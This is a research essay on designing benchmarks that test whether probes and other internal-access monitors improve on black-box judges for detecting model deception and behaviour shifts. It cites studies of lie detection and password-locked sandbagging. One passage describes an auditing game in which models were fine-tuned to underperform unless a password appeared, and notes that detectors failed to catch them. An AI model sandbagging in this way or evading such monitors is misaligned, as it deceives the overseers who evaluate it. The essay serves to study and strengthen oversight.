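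NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* announces the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge as an official track for 2026, on an experimental basis. The track welcomes confirmations and partial replications as well as failures to reproduce a result. Papers must first be accepted by the journal TMLR and must concern work published since 2025. Researchers could use this track to repeat a published comparison with a stronger judge or a better-tuned probe. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP is a smaller venue whose topics include faulty metrics and invalid comparisons.

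All of these venues judge finished work, so researchers still decide what to submit after seeing the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents psychology's use of preregistration and registered reports as a precedent for interpretability research, where neither appears to have become standard practice. Until that changes, an informal post like DeepMind's is one of the few ways to report a failed comparison without first turning it into an impressive paper.

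## What would a convincing generalization benchmark require?

A benchmark is a fixed test that many research groups can run on their own methods. If its organizers promise in advance to publish every entry, the results will be available whichever side wins. The organizers also make most of the choices that can decide a comparison, such as the access model, so one careful design can replace dozens of improvised ones.

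### The decision and the target

A benchmark organizer should start from a decision that someone has to make. Suppose a company already monitors its model with the best black-box method it can afford, and is about to let the model handle new kinds of request. It has to decide whether to pay for internal access as well. The benchmark should therefore measure added value under shift, meaning how much internal access improves on the black-box method when monitoring the new requests. The company also has to specify the smallest improvement it would pay for, such as an extra 0.03 AUROC, which means correctly ranking three more pairs of positive and negative examples in every hundred.

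A suitable target is what the model would do if a request changed in a stated way. For example, a predictor sees an ordinary run in which the model approved a signed request, and forecasts whether the model would still approve it without the signature. The organizers run the changed request many times to get the label. This task resembles forecasting behaviour on an input that is too dangerous to try. It also prevents a method with internal access from winning just by reading the answer the model is about to write, as a probe can when it forecasts the decision on the same request.

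Labels like these are cheap to produce. In one case in *Would this change your answer?*, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. An AI investigator finds such cases and tests edits to the prompt for about $1 to $2 per investigation. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change is at most 15 points. Each investigation yields up to four claims, so 12,800 claims would take at least 3,200 investigations, which would cost $3,200 to $6,400 before any discards. The organizer should report how many edits fall between 15 and 50 points, because leaving them out makes the task easier.

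Honesty needs its own benchmark, since its labels depend on evidence about what the model believes.

### Models and training data

The benchmark should use at least eight models from four or more families and exclude two families from the development material. Companies replace their models, and a method that works only on familiar ones would have to be redeveloped each time. Bakker and Louizos set a good example by choosing a probe before scoring it on a model from an outside family. Even within a known pool of models, transferring a probe can reduce its performance. Their transferred safety probes had AUROCs of 0.864 and 0.836 on two datasets, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for probes of the same type trained on the target model.

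Most of the models should be ordinary ones, with perhaps a quarter carrying planted rules so that the organizers can check the methods against a known answer. Some planted models should be harmless decoys, which reveal how many false alarms interpretability and black-box methods raise. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team fine-tuned five models. Some deliberately did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password, while the others were benign but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the underperformers using transcripts, prompts and deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. The probes detected deception in one underperforming model, but the odd habits also triggered them.

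Every team should receive the same labelled examples, drawn from about a dozen settings, and declare any other data it uses. Each setting should contain both outcomes, because if all the requests from one office end in refusal, a predictor can learn to recognize the office. David and colleagues suspect that their probes for malicious prompts similarly learned a mixture of intent and the surface features of particular datasets.

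### The sample size is the number of shifts

The company wants to know how a method will do after the next change, so the benchmark has to sample changes. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the true added value across shifts, and *v* the standard error that comes from having a limited number of rows in each shift. With *K* independent shifts,

standard error of the average added value = √((*τ*² + *v*²) / *K*)

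Adding rows reduces only *v*. If *τ* is 0.06, a test with two shifts of a million rows each has a standard error of 0.042. A test with 32 shifts of 200 rows each, with *v* at about 0.02, has a standard error of 0.011. The second test is nearly four times as precise, even though it uses 6,400 rows instead of two million.

To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of tests to reach that point, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher. If each shift has enough rows for *v* to be negligible, detecting 0.03 therefore takes

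*K* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.06 / 0.03)² ≈ 31.4

or about 32 shifts. Having to estimate *τ* from the results raises this to 34, and a *v* of 0.015 adds about two more.

The table shows what some existing collections could detect if *τ* is 0.06 and their datasets are independent. The figures allow for the extra uncertainty from estimating *τ* from few shifts. The row and dataset counts for Liars' Bench come from Cadenza Labs.

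| Collection | Rows | Usable shifts | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars' Bench | 72,863 | 7 | 0.08 |
| David and colleagues, malicious prompts | 168,440 | 7 | 0.08 |
| EleutherAI, lies of many kinds | 6,168 | 28 | 0.03 |

David and colleagues held out each of 29 datasets in turn, but they could calculate AUROC for only the seven that contained both malicious and harmless prompts. EleutherAI's collection has less than a tenth as many rows as Liars' Bench but could detect a difference less than half as large. Most of the head-to-head studies used few datasets or shifts. Huang and colleagues tested causal localization on ten shifts, McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six datasets, and Aletheia's Quest had ten hidden datasets.

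The 0.06 is an assumption, and the right value depends heavily on what the organizer compares. EleutherAI published its scores for six combinations of model and dataset. The difference between its white-box entry and its own judge ranged from −0.018 to 0.060, with a standard deviation of 0.026. The difference between the best supplied probe and the supplied judge varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Detecting a difference of 0.03 would take about eight shifts in the first case and about 350 in the second. These figures are rough because the six combinations involve only two datasets. The first difference varied less because the white-box entry contained the judge, so whatever made a dataset hard for the judge affected both scores and largely cancelled out. Testing whether internal signals improve a fixed black-box method therefore takes far fewer shifts than comparing two unrelated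 methods.

Small effects still take many shifts to detect. If *τ* is 0.06, it would take about 145 shifts to detect the benefit of at most 0.014 AUROC that Oldfield and colleagues found for original activations.

Shifts also have to be different from one another. If an organizer makes four versions of each of eight changes, and results for versions of the same change have a correlation of 0.5, the 32 shifts give only about as much information as 13 independent ones. Adding another version of the same change, such as a fifth set of typing errors, is easy but adds little information. Matching 32 independent shifts would take 80 of these correlated ones, with four versions of each of 20 changes.

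Most of the money should therefore go to inventing different shifts. Cadenza Labs offered each dataset team for Aletheia's Quest at most $27,000, including computing. At that rate, 32 teams would cost $864,000. Each team could build several datasets, and existing material would help. EleutherAI put together its 28 datasets during a month-long competition, partly by borrowing from earlier benchmarks.

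### Access, budgets and baselines

The benchmark needs three tracks, each with everything in the one before:

- Text: the recorded run, any written reasoning, a fixed number of follow-up questions to the model, and any LLM judge that fits the budget.
- Output probabilities: the same, plus the probabilities the model gave to its possible outputs.
- Internals: the same, plus activations, gradients and weights.

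The middle track matters because output probabilities can account for much of what looks like a benefit of internal access. In the hint experiment by Oldfield and colleagues, monitors that used the original activations had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models. The difference between the model's log-probabilities for the two possible answers gave AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96.

Teams may not run the changed request or alter the activations during the test, since doing either could reproduce the label. The main comparison should come in a second round, where every team starts from the best text entry and only some may add internal signals.

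Teams on every track should get equal working hours and the same limit on computing. Taylor and colleagues let the blue team prepare its methods beforehand and started the clock when it received the models, which sensibly avoids penalizing methods that take long to build. The computing limit needs thought because it determines which methods can enter. The limit in Aletheia's Quest came to 4.5 seconds per transcript, which rules out long reasoning by a large judge. The organizers should also record how much time and computing each entry uses, so they can rank entries on that as well.

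The organizers should supply tuned versions of the main black-box baselines, including a fine-tuned judge, even when the text seems to contain no clue for them to use. EleutherAI built 120 conversations in which Gemma 3 27B answered different trivia questions with the same claim that it didn't know the answer. It could reliably answer half of the questions. Three judges still separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Language models learn from similar text, so a judge can use its own ability to answer a question to predict whether another model can. Checking whether a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82. Without the judges' scores, a probe that scored 0.75 on these conversations would seem to have found hidden knowledge.

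The main score should include targets on which text alone does well. The company will meet such easy cases too, and removing them would overstate the benefit it can expect. But *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* gives a good scientific reason to exclude these targets, since they can't show that activations contain anything extra. The organizers can therefore report the harder targets separately.

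Methods with internal access also need a positive control to check that they can read activations at all. Oldfield and colleagues added a random vector to a model's activations, with a positive or negative sign, and trained a monitor to report the sign. The monitor succeeded even though the text contained no information about the sign.

### Sealing the test

During a tuning period of, say, six weeks, teams can use the dozen development settings as they like, and they should practise by leaving out one setting at a time. A public leaderboard is of limited use. Aletheia's Quest accepted entries every half hour, which allowed each team more than a thousand tries. EleutherAI found that once its scores were near the ceiling, entries whose scores differed by a few thousandths could behave very differently on a new kind of deception. One validation score a week would be enough to catch bugs.

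Scores on visible data can be poor predictors of scores on hidden data. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) compares public and hidden scores in a competition between AI agents. Their rank correlation was 0.62 on the planning track and −0.13 on the execution track, where one team moved eight places. The reported *p*-values imply only about 11 teams per track, so the true correlation for execution could be moderate. Even so, nobody could have confidently picked the best agent from the public scores.

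The organizers should keep whole kinds of shift secret, not just new examples of familiar ones. A team that knows the test contains typing errors can train on them, and the test then measures performance on a known problem. Aletheia's Quest kept kinds of shift secret by asking outside teams for datasets covering types of lie that Liars' Bench did not include, and telling the teams to keep those datasets private until the competition ended.

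Half of the test shifts should be built after teams submit their final code, so that nobody can leak them or train on them. The people who build these shifts shouldn't know which entries are ahead, and they should work from changes that companies report having faced. The shifts can also include models released after the deadline. A probe fitted to one network may not run on another, so teams have to submit a complete procedure that takes the standard training examples, collects a new model's activations and fits the predictor without human help.

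Each entry then runs once, and the organizers release no scores until every run has finished. If someone improves a method afterwards, it needs to be tested on new shifts. Taylor and colleagues tried several more techniques after their game and warn that success with these is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

### Scoring, verdicts and release

For each shift, the organizers calculate the AUROC of the best text method with and without internal signals. They average the differences with equal weight and base the interval around that average on how much the differences vary between shifts. They should also report the share of cases caught at a threshold fixed before the test and the result for every shift.

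The benchmark should separately score cases in which rewording the question changes the answer the model gives without a hint. Oldfield and colleagues found that on these unstable cases, the log-probability method's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on stable cases. Monitors that used the original activations also did worse but kept the highest average, often with a larger lead than on the stable cases. A small average benefit across all cases can therefore hide a useful benefit on the unstable ones. The organizers can identify the unstable cases without looking at any predictor's scores, so they can fairly name this subgroup in advance.

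With 32 shifts and *τ* at 0.06, the 95% interval is about ±0.022. That leads to three possible verdicts:

| Average added value | What the interval rules out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.022 | Zero | For internal access |
| Below 0.008 | The 0.03 that the company would pay for | Against it, for this decision |
| 0.008 to 0.022 | Neither | Uninformative |

If the true value is 0.015, nearly half of such benchmarks would fall in the last row. With about 64 shifts, the interval shrinks to ±0.015 and the middle range disappears.

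A conclusion that internal access helps should also hold on the distribution shifts built after the deadline. The gain should also exceed what the same method gains from a text classifier trained on the same labels, since otherwise the labels may explain it. A conclusion that internal access doesn't help requires that the internal-access entries passed the sign test and were tuned as much as the competing entries. Some results are uninformative regardless of the confidence interval. If the text method already scores 0.99, internal signals can add almost no improvement, and if every method scores at chance, the labels may be wrong.

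After scoring, the organizers should publish the hidden data, the code, and every entry's prediction on every row, including entries from teams that would rather withdraw. Outsiders can't check the labels of a test that stays private. Once the test is public, later models may train on it, so it shouldn't be reused, and the next edition needs new distribution shifts.

### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

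*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, announced in July 2026, that uses almost the same target. The competition builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), in which AI systems compete on very hard problems. An entry receives a problem, a model that solved it, and a type of alteration, and has to predict whether the model would still be right after the alteration.

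The organizers list seven types of changes to a problem, including rewording it, renaming its variables, adding irrelevant facts, and removing a premise so that no solution exists. For each problem, they write a short program that computes the answer from the numbers in the question, so they can generate as many variants with known answers as they want. On one problem, rewording cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%. The label is "not robust" if the model fails on most of the variants.

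The planned benchmark has 150 training problems, 30 private test problems and at least eight models, which gives about 240 test cases. Entries run offline, with up to an hour per problem on eight GPUs. One track covers all models, and the other covers only models with fewer than ten billion parameters so that compute-intensive methods such as SAEs can be entered. Entries are scored on accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. In early tests on one model with eight billion parameters, a probe reached 58% and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning reached 69%. The uncertainties were 7.5 and 10 points respectively, so the order could easily change. A third baseline estimated how much the model had memorized.

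Entries to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* closed on 25 October, according to the competition's website. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026, and the workshop is due on 11 December.

Whoever wins, the result will provide little evidence about whether internal access helps, because teams may combine weights, activations, output probabilities and black-box statistics however they like, and the tracks are divided by model size rather than by the type of access a method uses. The planned baselines also omit the obvious black-box alternative of rewording the problem, running the model again and checking whether its answer changes. An hour on eight GPUs may well be enough to do this. Štefánik and colleagues expect a model's ordinary behaviour on the original problem to be insufficient in most cases, but they call this an assumption.

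The competition also tests less generalization than its subject suggests. An entry has to forecast the effect of an alteration, but faces little shift itself. The public data cover every type of model in the test, and the paper names the types of alteration, so the problems are the main thing that is new. According to the website, the organizers choose one robust and one unreliable model for each problem. If the same few models keep appearing as the robust one, an entry could score well by recognizing the model.

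The hidden problems are a strength, but the planned leaderboard shows scores on the private test set in real time, which creates a risk of overfitting. A limit on submissions reduces that risk without removing it. The planned uncertainty intervals treat the 240 cases as independent, though they come from only 30 problems. To find out whether access to activations helps, the organizers could still ask the leading teams for versions of their entries that don't use activations and run those on the same problems, which would take little extra work.

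### How the existing benchmarks compare

The table rates seven benchmarks against the specification. "New shifts" means changes that a predictor has not met in training.

| Benchmark | Labels | Realism | Equal terms for both kinds of access | Strong text baseline | New shifts | Sealed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pando* | Certain | Low | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| AuditBench | Planted and checked | Fairly low | No | Yes | Not tested | No |
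| Liars' Bench | Partly disputed | Mixed | Left to users | Left to users | Up to 7 | No |
| Aletheia's Quest | Inferred from other answers | Mixed | Mostly | Yes, with a small judge | 10 | Yes |
| Sandbagging game | Checked with a password | Fairly low | No, one team used both | Partly | Too few models | Yes |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Measured | High | Yes | Yes | Not tested | No |
| AIMO challenge | Measured | Fairly high | No | No | Mainly new problems | Partly |

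Aletheia's Quest comes closest to meeting the specification. Its organizers set out to measure how much white-box access contributes beyond black-box tools, and they hid whole datasets. However, it has about a third of the shifts it would need if *τ* is 0.06, and its labels rest on inferences about belief. *Would this change your answer?* has better labels and a cleaner comparison of access, but it doesn't test its tools under a defined shift. Combining its target and labels with the hidden datasets of Aletheia's Quest would meet most of the specification.

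### Tensions that a better design can't remove

Planting a behaviour in a model makes the labels certain, but a company wants to know about behaviour that nobody planted. The three tools in *Would this change your answer?* had all helped in earlier tests on models with planted behaviours, but none of them helped with natural ones. Planted behaviours may leave unusually clear traces in the activations, or the predictor in the newer test may have read transcripts well enough not to need help. The earlier tests differed from the newer one in too many ways to tell. A benchmark could separate these explanations by testing the same predictor and tools on both kinds of model. If the results for planted and natural behaviour differed, the company should follow the result for natural behaviour.

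A benchmark may filter the natural behaviour it tests. *Would this change your answer?* uses language models to remove cases without a coherent cause, such as a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after any small edit. The filters barely affected its conclusions, but a company can't filter its own requests in this way, so a benchmark should report results with and without the filters.

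Comparing methods that have the same information shows whether the activations add anything, and comparing methods at the same cost shows which one to buy. Organizers can make both comparisons with one set of entries. The cost comparison goes out of date sooner, because a judge that is too expensive this year may be cheap next year. If the organizers publish the resources each entry used, anyone can recalculate the ranking at new prices.

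The hardest problem is that a benchmark can include only shifts that someone anticipated and judged safe to test. The interval around the average result applies only to shifts of that kind. It doesn't cover a model's first real opportunity to do serious harm, which is the case that motivates much of this research.

Organizers can at least check whether the value added by internal access changes as shifts get further from the training settings. Outsiders could rank the shifts by that distance before anyone sees the scores, and organizers could then plot the added value against the rank. If internal access adds 0.05 on nearby shifts and nothing on distant ones, there is little reason to rely on it for shifts more distant than those tested. If the benefit holds steady or grows, the case for relying on it is stronger, but it is still an extrapolation from the 32 shifts that people were able to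 think of.
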